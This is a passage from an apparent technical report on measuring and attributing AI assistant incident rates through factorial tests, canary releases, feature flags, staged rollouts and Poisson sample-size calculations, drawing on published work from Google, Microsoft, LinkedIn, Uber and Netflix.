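Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley (2024), in *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery*, found much more cause for concern. They studied 27 important A/B tests at a large e-commerce company over four months, using data from nearly 1.8 billion user sessions. For each test, they took the 50 other new features or designs that users most often encountered in the same sessions and estimated whether each altered the test's effect on purchases. On average, 21.4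 per cent did. Accounting for them significantly changed the estimated effect in 71 per cent of the tests. In 68 per cent, the usual estimate was positive but the adjusted one was either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers used the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, so some of the interactions will be chance findings. They also recorded which other features users saw, which the change being tested can affect. Someone who likes a new search page may stay longer and see more of the other new features, which can look like an interaction. In the researchers' simulations, interactions biased the usual estimates only when exposure to one change was correlated with exposure to another. They also warn that the results come from one company. Still, 1.8 billion sessions can reveal interactions that a single day's data would miss,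 and the researchers looked at the changes that users most often saw together.

Two changes to the same page can interact strongly, as a case at LinkedIn shows. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, accepts that most interactions between tests are small, but describes a team that tested new messages and a redesign on the same subscription page at the same time. In the standard analysis, the best redesign gave a 26.2 per cent improvement, averaged over the different messages users saw. Among users who saw the original message, the improvement was 48.6 per cent. The best new message alone gave 62.3 per cent, and the two together gave 96 per cent, less than the sum of their separate effects. A similar problem arose at LinkedIn with three machine-learning models that served nearly the same users. The models appeared equally responsible in the standard report, but a joint analysis found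 that one was mainly responsible.

Spotify has found that interactions are rare when tests change different parts of the product. They are more likely when two tests change the same feature, such as the ranking of the home feed, because the changes affect users through some of the same steps.

### Failures that need several conditions

Software engineers have studied how many conditions must coincide before a program fails. For example, a program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most failures need only one or two conditions, progressively fewer need three or more, and nearly all need no more than six. NIST (2016) added that no one, including its own researchers, had found a failure that needed more than six.

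NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies of medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database, network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. In each study, the most complicated failures needed four to six conditions at once. The researchers in the collision-avoidance study planted the errors themselves, and NIST calls the data as a whole "certainly not conclusive".

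This is reassuring about very complicated combinations, but not about pairs. A failure that needs two conditions is a pure interaction, so an engineer who tests each condition alone will never see it. Testers can find such failures with relatively few tests by including every pair of settings in at least one test. The four-cell plan for audience, features and volume does this. It would expose any failure that always occurs when two of the new settings coincide, but it would not show which pair was responsible.

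AI incidents are harder to catch than ordinary software failures because the same conditions seldom produce them every time. With the new audience and the new feature together, the assistant has an incident in about one session in 17,000, so even a thousand test sessions with that combination would probably not produce one. Testers of ordinary software can also list the settings to combine, whereas much of what affects an assistant's behavior is in the user's free-form request.

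### Whether the findings apply to AI incidents

Product metrics describe what usually happens, so they can miss changes in rare incidents. The interaction in the running example adds 26 incidents per million sessions. Even if each one turned a satisfied user into a dissatisfied one, the share of satisfied users would fall by only 0.0026 percentage points, which no ordinary A/B test would detect.

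Measuring incidents directly would help but would require far more data. Suppose analysts searched 200,000 comparisons, including one for the assistant's incident rate, and only that one had a real interaction. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they would need more than 5 million sessions in each of the four cells to have a 50% chance of finding it. A search like Microsoft's could therefore find almost no interactions in a product where interactions cause a large share of the incidents.

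Companies also try not to test changes together when they expect them to clash. Microsoft gives the example of one test that turns an advertisement's text red and another that turns its background red. It can keep such tests apart, and LinkedIn separates tests that would break the product if users met both. The company that Abbasi and colleagues studied also arranged its tests to avoid likely interactions. Published interaction rates therefore leave out many of the combinations that engineers considered dangerous. This is less of a problem for Microsoft's four products, because the company did not separate tests there, though its engineers may still have avoided obvious clashes when designing the tests.

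A product launch often combines changes that will affect each other. In OpenAI's December expansion of dots, for example, people are likely to use the payment feature and the stored passwords in the same purchase.

Medicine may be a better guide than web testing, because doctors worry about rare harms from combined treatments. Abbasi and colleagues note that in some clinical trials 10 to 20 per cent of participants are receiving more than one experimental treatment. The recommended practice is to measure interactions during the trial, which can prevent harm after the treatments go on sale. Severe interactions may lead to warning labels or rules that exclude some patients from trials.

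### Interactions inside a language model

An assistant's features usually share one model, and often one context window, the text the model works from when it replies. Two features can therefore affect each other even if different teams built them and users see them on different screens.

The clearest measurements so far come from training. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained a small language model with 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five published improvements, running each combination at least twice with different random starting points. Sengupta measured the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

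The main gains were mostly additive. The largest main effect reduced the loss by 0.098, while the largest interaction between two improvements was 0.012. But six of the ten pairwise interactions were larger than the margin of error. For example, a new training method called Muon reduced the loss by about 0.063 in models with standard attention layers, but only by about 0.038 in models where Sengupta had replaced most of those layers with a different design. This calculation assumes that three-way interactions are negligible, because the experiment cannot separate them from pairwise ones. A gate on the attention layers reduced the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the basic model, but it made almost no difference on average across the tested combinations.

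The experiment also suggests that Li's percentages may be too low. Sengupta first estimated the random error with Li's method, which assumes that most effects are zero, and none of the interactions stood out. Repeated runs then showed that the true random error was only about a sixth of that estimate, and the six interactions stood out against this smaller error. Li's method may have missed small interactions in the same way.

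These models were small, and loss is an average over ordinary text, so the results do not show how training changes combine to affect rare harms. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it suspected that changes that had each looked beneficial were harmful in combination.

Instructions in a prompt can also interact. *TCARD* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 optional parts of a prompt, three at a time, on arithmetic problems. Its design draws on earlier findings that one prompting technique can strengthen, weaken or cancel another, and that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. If that happens in a deployed assistant, a feature that adds several instructions to the prompt could weaken an unrelated safety instruction. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) describes a way to measure interactions between single words by comparing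 an adjective's influence on the model with and without a second adjective in the prompt.

### What a team can assume before it has its own data

For ordinary product metrics, a team can reasonably assume that changes to unrelated parts of a product will not interact enough to alter a decision. The e-commerce results are a reason to check that assumption for the most important tests, especially when many users encounter both changes in the same session.

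For incidents, the team should first check whether the changes can affect the same session. If they can, combining their separate effects gives only a provisional estimate, which for the assistant would be far too low. Li's finding about synergy suggests that such estimates are more often too low than too high. If both changes have main effects on incidents, the chance of an interaction is about one in three, based on Li's figures. Those figures come from products such as clutches and paper, and nobody knows how well they apply to AI systems.

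A team that cannot test everything has good reason to start with pairs, since one or two conditions are enough to cause most software failures. Testing only pairs becomes less safe as the number of changes grows. A system with 12 factors has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and Li's percentages imply that about 7 two-factor and 15 three-factor interactions are active.

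## What canary releases and feature flags can separate

Companies that run online services already release most changes gradually. Engineers built their rollout tools mainly to limit the damage from a bad release, but some also produce comparisons that could fill in the missing cells of the assistant's table. Each tool varies some things and holds others fixed, which determines what a developer can learn from it.

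| Tool | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release with a control running alongside | Software version | Date, and the mix of users if traffic is split at random | Effect of everything in the release |
| Feature flag with random assignment | One feature | Date, kind of user, rest of the release | Effect of that feature |
| Ring rollout | Audience, amount of use and date | Software version | Combined effect of all three |
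| Percentage ramp | Share of users with the feature, step by step | The feature and the target audience | Effect of the feature, within each step |
| Holdback | Whether users have the feature after its launch | Date and kind of user | Continuing effect of the feature |

### Canary releases

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it there. The part with the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Both run at the same time, so a busy Monday or a network fault should affect both. If the service also splits its traffic at random, the difference in error rates between the canary and the control measures the effect of the release.

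Suppose a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives 5 per cent of the traffic. The error rate of the whole service rises to only 1 per cent, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise, so they need to record errors separately for each version. Google recommends pausing the release and rolling it back, or calling in an engineer, if the canary's error rate is too far from the control's.

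The alternative is to replace the whole service and compare it with its own past. Google calls this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. A team that releases on a Monday may be comparing a working day with a weekend. The assistant's rise from 20 to 60 incidents per million sessions comes from this kind of before-and-after comparison.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automates these decisions at Google, where it evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system needs at least five minutes of data and runs checks such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. If any check fails, the evaluation fails, and a separate rollout tool rolls back the change or alerts someone. Davidovič and Beyer think the system has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need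 a formal review.

Google's system tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. That is enough to decide whether to stop a release, but a canary that carries several changes shows only their combined effect. Suppose one release contains both the assistant's new feature and a new model, and the canary has 30 incidents per million sessions against the control's 20. The feature may have added 10 and the model nothing, or the feature may have added 15 while the model removed 5. Rolling back the release would return the rate to 20, but the developer still wouldn't know which change was responsible.

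Frequent releases help because each one contains fewer changes. Google recommends them partly for this reason, and reports that new software versions and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents.

A canary also tests a release only on people who already use the service. Before the launch, a canary with just the new feature would not have measured the feature's much larger effect on new users.

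### Feature flags and holdbacks

A feature flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without a new release. A developer can install the same software for everyone with the feature switched off, then turn it on for some users. Any other changes in the release affect both groups.

The comparison is fair only if the developer chooses the users at random. Companies often use flags to give a feature to one country, one price plan or everyone who asks for it, and those users differ from the rest in other ways. Developers usually randomise by hashing each user's ID into an effectively random number and switching the feature on for a certain range of numbers. The same ID always produces the same number, so users keep the same version when they return.

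Randomising by user also avoids a problem with splitting traffic request by request. Google points out that a canary's response can change what the user's device sends next, and the control may receive that next request. In a conversation with an assistant, nearly every message depends on the previous reply. If both versions replied in the same conversation, the developer could not tell which one had caused a problem for the user.

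The developer could have measured the assistant's interaction during the launch by admitting the new audience as planned and using a randomised flag to switch the feature on for only half of them. In the first week, 5 million sessions without the feature would have had about 120 incidents, and 5 million with it about 300. The developer would have known within days that the feature was adding 36 incidents per million sessions among new users, and would have had 180 fewer incidents that week.

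Once everyone has a feature, there is no control group. A holdback preserves one by withholding the feature from a small random group after the launch. If 5 per cent of the assistant's new users did not get the feature, their 500,000 sessions a week would have about 12 incidents, compared with 30 at everyone else's rate.

Holdbacks are most useful when something else changes later. Suppose the developer gives the feature to old users first and admits a new audience six months later. The rate rises from 30 to 60 incidents per million, seemingly because of the newcomers. If the developer also withholds the feature from a random 5 per cent of the newcomers, it will see that this group has only 24.

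This works only if the holdback withholds one change at a time. Comparison with a group that stays on the entire old version can only show the combined effect of all the changes. Holdbacks also leave some users without a feature that may be useful, and a developer can hardly justify withholding one that makes the assistant safer.

### Ring rollouts

Many companies release software to increasingly large groups, called rings. The first ring is usually the developers and other staff, the next is outside volunteers, and the last is the public. Each step brings in different people and more use, and happens later than the one before. If incidents become more common in the public ring, the cause could be the new users, the heavier load or something else that happened around the same time.

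Good results in an early ring may not carry over to the next. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, observe that Microsoft's employees use its products in similar ways because they work for the same organisation on similar tasks. Volunteers are more varied and tend to trigger new bugs. They are also more active than most users, so they are good at reporting problems but don't represent the public.

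Microsoft's solution, which Xia and colleagues call controlled rollout, is to run a randomised test inside each ring, so that only some of the people in it get the change. The conditions for moving to the next ring get stricter as the rings grow. They rely partly on guardrail metrics, measures such as the crash rate that a release should not make worse.

| Ring | Number of users | Usual length | Conditions for moving on |
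|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogfood" (developers and staff volunteers) | Up to several hundred | Days to a week | People are using the feature, and no serious bug worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
| Internal (staff who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | Same limit on guardrail metrics, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Measures closest to the feature improve, and nothing else gets worse |
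| Production (the public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature does what the team wanted, possibly with some trade-offs |

Microsoft alerts the team when a metric crosses a set threshold, and teams can have the system shut down an extremely harmful rollout automatically. Xia and colleagues reviewed hundreds of rollouts in Microsoft Office during 2018. In the two staff rings, 35 per cent of rollouts produced a significant change in a guardrail metric, and in 79 per cent of those cases the change appeared within three days. About 30 per cent of rollouts in the two outer rings also moved a guardrail metric, usually by less than 10 per cent.

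A traditional ring rollout would have missed most of the smaller effects. According to Xia and colleagues, comparing a metric before and after a release reliably detects only changes of 10 per cent or more, whereas a randomised test can often detect changes below 1 per cent.

One of their cases also shows that volunteers' opinions can mislead. On Android phones, the Word team tried a new default view that made documents easier to edit, and most of the volunteers who commented liked it. In the randomised test, engagement rose among the roughly 30 per cent of users who edited or created documents but fell among those who only read them. Users also switched away from the default view within five seconds 13 per cent more often, and the team redesigned the feature.

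For the assistant, a controlled rollout would show the feature adding 10 incidents per million in a ring of existing users and 36 in a later ring of new users. Both figures would be sound, but the difference of 26 might reflect the date or the amount of traffic as well as the audience, because all three changed between the rings. The developer could rule out the date by running the test in both rings during the same weeks.

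### How a percentage ramp can reverse a result

A percentage ramp gives a feature to a growing share of users, perhaps 10 per cent and then 50 per cent. This limits the harm if the feature is bad. But if the incident rate changes for some other reason during the ramp, combining the data from all the steps can give a wrong estimate of the feature's effect.

Suppose the assistant's developer gives the feature to old users one week and admits the new audience the next. Over the same two weeks, the developer also gradually rolls out a clearer confirmation screen that cuts the incident rate by a sixth in both audiences. For simplicity, assume 10 million sessions each week.

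| | Sessions with old screen | Incidents per million | Sessions with new screen | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, old users | 9 million | 30 | 1 million | 25 |
| Week 2, new users | 5 million | 60 | 5 million | 50 |
| Both weeks together | 14 million | 40.7 | 6 million | 45.8 |

The new screen is safer in both weeks but looks more dangerous in the combined figures, because five-sixths of its sessions were in the second week, when incidents were more common, compared with about a third of the old screen's. A developer that looked only at the bottom row would probably remove a screen that was preventing incidents.

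This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) reports from Microsoft's experience that gradual ramps make it easy to pick the wrong winner this way.

The remedy is to compare the two versions within each period. To get a single figure, the developer can average each version's weekly rates, giving every week the same weight for both versions:

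adjusted rate = (week 1's share of all sessions × rate in week 1) + (week 2's share × rate in week 2)

Each week had half the sessions, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 for the old screen and 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 37.5 for the new one. The new screen is again better by a sixth.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) tests this remedy on a simulated fantasy football site with 2 million users. The site tries a new page meant to sell more premium accounts. When a constant 10 per cent of users see the new page, 3.71 per cent of them buy one, compared with 3.90 per cent of those who see the current page. If the site raises the share to 50 per cent halfway through, the new page looks better in the combined figures, at 3.95 per cent against 3.62. Weighting the two periods equally gives 3.73 per cent for the new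 page and 3.89 for the current one, nearly the same as when the share is constant.

According to the blog, this is not strictly Simpson's paradox, because the new page really is better for people who visit often. They tend to arrive early, so the new page does better in the first period (3.40 per cent against 2.95) and worse in the second (4.06 against 4.83). The adjusted average is correct for the site's users as a whole but does not show that the two groups respond differently. A developer investigating incidents would also want the separate figures.

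A simpler option is to use only the data from the last step of the ramp. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog accepts this if the step lasts long enough to be representative, such as a full week when behaviour depends on the day of the week. It may not work if users keep the version they first received, because the last step then assigns only people who did not visit earlier, so frequent users are underrepresented.

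The same error can happen when an algorithm adjusts the traffic shares. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test that automatically sent more traffic to whichever message had the better running average. After the eighth day it sent most of the traffic to message A, although message B had done better on most days. In other marketing tests with constant shares, Fiez and colleagues found that response rates varied a lot from day to day but the gaps between messages were steadier. This is good evidence for comparing messages within the same period, at least in marketing.

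Uneven groups can also mislead without a ramp. In an advertising test described in *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025), people who seldom bought anything were more likely to be in the group with the new algorithm. The two groups had similar results overall, and the new algorithm's advantage appeared only when the analysts compared similar users. If the estimated effect still changes as the share of users with the new version grows, users may be affecting one another. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) suggests this explanation for one LinkedIn test.

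### Uber's rules for ramping up and stopping

Uber's engineers designed their rollout system partly to make attribution easier. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, warn that after a badly managed release "it is hard to attribute the degradation to a specific feature". Their system gives each feature its own rollout with its own control group, so if a metric gets worse, the team knows which feature to examine.

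In a typical rollout, 1 per cent of users get the feature on the first day and another 1 per cent serve as the control group. Both groups then grow to 5, 20 and 50 per cent before everyone gets the feature. Analysts leave out the remaining users, who also have the old version. Keeping the two groups equal in size at every step prevents Simpson's paradox. If the assistant's developer had compared 1 million sessions with each screen in the first week and 5 million with each in the second, the combined rates would have been 55 for the old screen and 45.8 for the new one.

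The system checks for harm every hour. An ordinary statistical test would cause many false alarms, because each of the 168 checks in a week is another chance for random variation to look significant. Uber therefore uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence so that the chance of any false alarm stays below a chosen limit however many checks are run. The test also has to allow for people who use the app repeatedly, since ten sessions from one person provide less information than ten sessions from different people. Without that correction, Uber's false alarm rate exceeded the 5 per cent limit.

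If the test finds significant harm, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can switch the feature off. The absence of an alarm does not show that the feature is safe, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because there may not be enough data yet. They propose three rules for when to expand:

- Under a time-based rule, the feature moves to the next step after a fixed period without an alarm.
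- A power-based rule expands the groups just enough to detect the smallest harm the developers care about.
- A risk-based rule estimates how much damage the feature might do at the next step, and limits the chance that it exceeds a set amount.

Whichever rule the team uses, the system should release the feature to everyone only when it has enough data to detect that smallest harm.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on data from a real rollout, adding artificial harm that averaged 5 per cent. All the rules detected it in at least 97 per cent of trials and raised false alarms in no more than 1.5 per cent. The risk-based rule was fastest, at 44 hours on average, and the slower of two time-based schedules took 58 hours. But the metric was an event that happened in about 70 per cent of sessions, so the same rules would take much longer to detect a rise in rare incidents.

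### Many flags at once

Uber runs rollouts of different features in parallel. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results and are hard for engineers to track in an emergency.

Independent random assignment removes most of the contamination. If each flag uses a different hash function, a user's group in one test is unrelated to their group in another. Suppose the assistant's developer tests its feature on half of the users and a new model on a separately chosen half. If the new model adds 10 incidents per million, it raises the average rate by about 5 per million both with and without the feature, so it does not affect the comparison.

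Two feature flags that independently randomize sessions, each with a 50/50 split, produce a full factorial design even if the teams running them don't coordinate. Overlapping tests on large websites work the same way. Of 10 million sessions, each of the four combinations of flag settings would get about 2.5 million.

If each change has reached only 10 per cent of users, though, just 1 per cent have both. Those users account for 100,000 sessions a week, which is too few to measure their incident rate. If one team finishes its ramp before the other begins, nobody has the second change without the first, so the teams cannot measure the interaction. Two teams that want to know how their changes combine should keep both flags near 50 per cent for some of the same period.

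### Multi-Experiment Analysis

Real tests usually overlap only partly, because many users are in just one of them. On the LinkedIn subscription page where a message test and a redesign overlapped, 58.5 per cent of the users in the analysis were in both tests, 32.3 per cent were only in the redesign test and 9.1 per cent were only in the message test. Hosseini developed Multi-Experiment Analysis for cases like this. It uses tests that different teams started independently to recover most of what a planned factorial design would have shown.

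Suppose the assistant's developer is testing a payment feature and a stored-password feature. A user encounters the payment test when they try to buy something, whether or not the feature is on for them, and encounters the password test when they visit a site that needs a login.

The analyst first groups users by which tests they encountered, regardless of which versions they got. Within each group, the analyst then compares users who got only new versions with users who got only old versions.

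| Tests the user met | Share of sessions | Incidents per million, old versions | Incidents per million, new versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 20% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Password only | 30% | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 10% | 40 | 140 | 100 |

The remaining 40 per cent of sessions come from users who met neither test, so launching the features would not affect them. The last step is to average the differences, weighting each group by its size:

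(20 × 10 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 100) / 60 = 25

Launching both features would therefore add 25 incidents per million among users who encounter at least one of them, or 15 per million across the whole service. An analyst who looked only at users who encountered both tests would have predicted an increase of 100 per million.

The same method can estimate the effect of one feature if the other has already launched. Suppose that, among users who met both tests, either feature alone raises the rate from 40 to 50 incidents per million. If payments stay off, stored passwords add 10 incidents per million among users who met the password test. If payments have launched, stored passwords add 90 among those who met both tests and 10 among the rest, for an average of (10 × 90 + 30 × 10) / 40 = 30. The password team could therefore measure an increase of 10 or 30, depending on whether the payment team launches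 its feature.

These averages cover different groups of users, which can cause confusion when choosing what to launch. In one of Hosseini's simulations, launching one change alone improves the outcome by 4 points among the 30 per cent of users it affects, while launching two changes improves it by 2.35 points among the 51 per cent they affect. Hosseini calls the joint launch the worst option, but both options improve the outcome by 1.2 points when averaged over all users.

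The method depends mainly on the assumption that the version a user gets in one test does not affect whether they encounter another. Hosseini calls this Arm-Trigger Invariance. Without it, the group sizes would change after a launch, and the weights would be wrong. The users who encounter the second test could also differ depending on which version of the first test they had.

Two notification tests at LinkedIn violated the assumption. In the first test, 96 per cent of users with the old version never encountered the second test, compared with 79 per cent of those with the new version. The new notifications had made users about five times as likely to encounter it. LinkedIn checks for this automatically, and the check raised a warning in about 4 per cent of the documented analyses. The problem may be more common with AI assistants, because a feature that lets an assistant do more will often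 lead people to use its other features too.

Even when the assumption fails, the breakdown of users can help a team find out what went wrong. In another case at LinkedIn, two tests seemed to harm the same metrics. Hosseini's method traced most of the harm to a platform migration, so the company avoided shutting down both tests.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so Hosseini recommends analysing only two or three overlapping tests together. Even two may be difficult to analyse when the outcome is incidents. In the assistant example, users who encountered both tests account for 1 million of 10 million weekly sessions. Only a quarter of those sessions have both features, and they would produce about 35 incidents.

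### What these tools miss

A randomised comparison cannot detect a cause that affects both groups equally. Suppose an outside supplier updates a model that the whole assistant uses, and the rate doubles both with and without the new feature. The comparison would correctly show that the feature did not cause the increase, but it would not identify what did. Google therefore recommends checking a service against fixed targets as well as comparing its canary with its control.

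Changes outside the flag can also affect only one group. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) gives the example of engineers fixing a bug in the control version but not in the new one. In another of its cases, a new version of a website appeared to raise a metric by 2 per cent, but most of the effect came from a single seven-hour period in which an editorial error had made the two versions differ. The effect disappeared when the analysts removed those hours.

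Shared infrastructure can make a harmless change look bad. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which both versions shared a limited cache of recent results. The old version had much more traffic, so its results filled most of the cache and the new version ran more slowly. The engineers solved this by adding a second control group the same size as the new version's group.

It can also hide harm. If the assistant's new feature uses so much computing power that the service slows for everyone, incidents may rise in both groups, and the difference between them will understate the harm. A developer could detect this by running the control group on separate servers, but differences between the servers might then bias the comparison.

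Rollout tools monitor only the metrics engineers choose, which is their most serious gap for AI incidents. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics, mostly signs of trouble such as failed requests and slow responses. It says in a footnote that its method for calculating a canary's cost leaves out incidents such as data leaks. If the assistant pays the wrong person, the servers may record a fast and successful request.

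Adding an incident count to the metrics would not be enough. Davidovič and Beyer admit that their comparisons work very badly for a metric that is usually zero. At 60 incidents per million sessions, a canary with 5 per cent of the assistant's traffic would have an incident in only about one in 67 five-minute periods. Their system also learns what is normal, so it will eventually stop flagging a dangerous release that a team keeps retrying.

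Many harms are also noticed only after the canary release has ended. A user may not notice a mistaken payment until the bank statement arrives, weeks after the developer has released the feature to everyone. The developer can still count that incident in the right group, but only if it recorded which version and flags the user had when the payment was made.

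## Volume: counts, rates and effects that appear only at scale

So far, we have assumed that the assistant's incident rate depends only on who uses it and which features they have, so ten times as many sessions would bring ten times as many incidents. But growth can also make each session riskier, or make people more likely to report what goes wrong. Either effect can look just like a dangerous new feature in the weekly totals.

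### Volume as exposure

The simplest model gives every session the same small risk, whatever happens in the others. The number of incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of

expected incidents = incident rate × exposure

and a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average. At the old rate of 20 per million, 10 million sessions would produce 200 incidents on average, and about 95 per cent of weeks would have between 172 and 228. A week with 600 is not bad luck.

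With smaller numbers, chance is harder to rule out. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to investigating suspected side effects of drugs, recommends calculating how likely the observed number of cases would be at the usual rate. It also suggests repeating the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, to allow for unreported ones. Suppose the assistant has 6 incidents in its first 100,000 sessions after the launch, when the old rate would produce 2 on average. The probability of 6 or more at the old rate is about 1.7 per cent, which is a good reason to look more closely.

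A trial with no incidents is easy to misread. If the expected number of incidents is *x*, the chance of seeing none is e^−*x*, which falls to 5 per cent when *x* is about 3. After *n* sessions without an incident, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk per session is therefore about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

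If the assistant's developer runs a trial of 100,000 sessions and sees no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million, 50% higher than the original rate. The trial would be good evidence against a rate of 60 per million, because at that rate only about one in 400 such trials would have no incidents. The upper limit also depends on how well the developer looks for incidents, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns about drug trials. If the logs catch only half of all incidents, the limit doubles to 60 per million.

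This is why some failures seem to appear only at scale. A failure with a constant rate of one in a million sessions would probably not occur in a test of 1,000 sessions, but it would happen about ten times a week in the expanded service.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model will respond harmfully, even if it usually refuses. Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so they use the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest they would expect in a much larger set. They tested this on older Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

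The method assumes that users will send the deployed model the same kinds of queries that testers did. A developer that admits a new audience while increasing volume breaks that assumption. If the forecast is then too low, the developer cannot tell whether the extrapolation was poor or the new users are asking for riskier things.

### How many sessions an answer takes

The Poisson model also shows how much data a developer needs to compare two rates. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs about

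sessions = 7.85 × (rate 1 + rate 2) / (rate 2 − rate 1)²

Detecting the rise from 20 to 60 per million sessions requires about 0.39 million sessions in each group. This is 7.85 × (20 + 60) / (60 − 20)², which gives an answer in millions of sessions when the rates are per million. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and 0.842 from the 80 per cent power.

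The interaction of 26 per million is calculated from four rates (20, 24, 30 and 60), and random variation in each makes the estimate less precise. Detecting the interaction therefore takes about 1.56 million sessions in each of the four cells (7.85 × 134 / 26² ≈ 1.56).

| What the developer wants to detect | Rates per million | Sessions in each group | Total sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise after the whole launch | 20, 60 | 0.39 million | 0.8 million |
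| Effect of the feature on new users | 24, 60 | 0.51 million | 1.0 million |
| Interaction of audience and feature | 20, 24, 30, 60 | 1.56 million | 6.2 million |
| Effect of the feature on old users | 20, 30 | 3.9 million | 7.9 million |
| Effect of the new audience without the feature | 20, 24 | 21.6 million | 43 million |

Detecting the interaction takes about eight times as many sessions as detecting the rise, so the developer can detect the rise well before identifying its cause. At 10 million sessions a week, the service reaches 0.39 million sessions in less than seven hours, and the developer already has plenty of data on the old rate.

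The interaction takes longer to detect partly because old users are now scarce. Suppose they still supply 1 million of the 10 million weekly sessions, and the developer switches the feature on for a random half of each audience. Detecting the interaction would then take about ten days. After a fully bundled launch, it could not be detected at any volume, because two of the four cells are empty. A service with 100,000 sessions a week, divided equally among the cells, would need more than a year.

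Small effects take the most data to detect, since halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed. This makes it hard to rule out any one change as a cause. The new audience on its own adds only 4 incidents per million, and the developer would need 43 million sessions to detect that increase.

These figures are too low if incidents come in clusters. If each fault causes a burst of five incidents, the developer learns about as much from each burst as from one independent incident, so it needs five times as many sessions.

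### When growth changes the rate

Overload is the most obvious way for volume to make each session riskier. A slow server might cause the assistant to lose part of a conversation, or to send a payment again because the first attempt seemed to fail. High volume can also overload the people some companies rely on to check an assistant's actions.

Overload can also set in suddenly. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) found in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* that data speeds on Netflix's connections to an internet provider fell slowly as traffic grew during the day, then dropped sharply once the connections became congested. If an assistant's servers behave similarly, the incident rate at 5 million sessions a week may be a poor predictor of the rate at 10 million.

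As the assistant becomes more popular, attackers who once ignored it may decide that it is worth their time. This raises the incident rate only if attacks grow faster than use.

Users also learn from one another. Suppose 2 of the original 20 weekly incidents happened because people copied risky tricks that other users had posted. If the service grows tenfold, ten times as many people can post tricks and up to ten times as many can copy each one, so these incidents could grow a hundredfold, to 200 a week. The other 18 would grow to 180, making 380 in total. The rate would almost double, from 20 to 38 per million, even if the features and the kind of people using them stayed the same.

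A fault in a shared model can affect many products at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. Shared faults need not raise the average incident rate, but they make bad weeks much worse. They also cause incidents to cluster, which makes the sample sizes above too small.

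### Why randomising users misses shared effects

Giving a feature to some users can affect others, for example by slowing the service for everyone. Statisticians call this interference, and the usual randomised test assumes it doesn't happen.

Spang and colleagues studied interference after Netflix capped the data rate of its video streams in 2020 to relieve congested networks. Congestion fell, but the cap coincided with Covid lockdowns, when internet use was changing rapidly. To separate the cap's effect from that of the lockdowns, the researchers ran an ordinary randomised test with Netflix. The capped streams had 5 per cent lower data speeds than the others, as if the cap had made congestion worse.

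The researchers then found two very similar connections between Netflix and the same internet provider. For five days, they capped 95 per cent of the traffic on one and 5 per cent on the other, covering about 14 million viewing sessions. On each connection, capped streams were again about 5 per cent slower than uncapped ones. But streams on the mostly capped connection were faster than uncapped streams on the mostly uncapped one, by 12 per cent if they were capped and 16 per cent if they were not.

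The cap had reduced congestion for everyone sharing the connection. Comparing users on the same connection could not detect that benefit, because both groups received it. One pair of connections is a small sample, but the two had performed similarly on most measures in the week before the test, so the difference is unlikely to be a coincidence.

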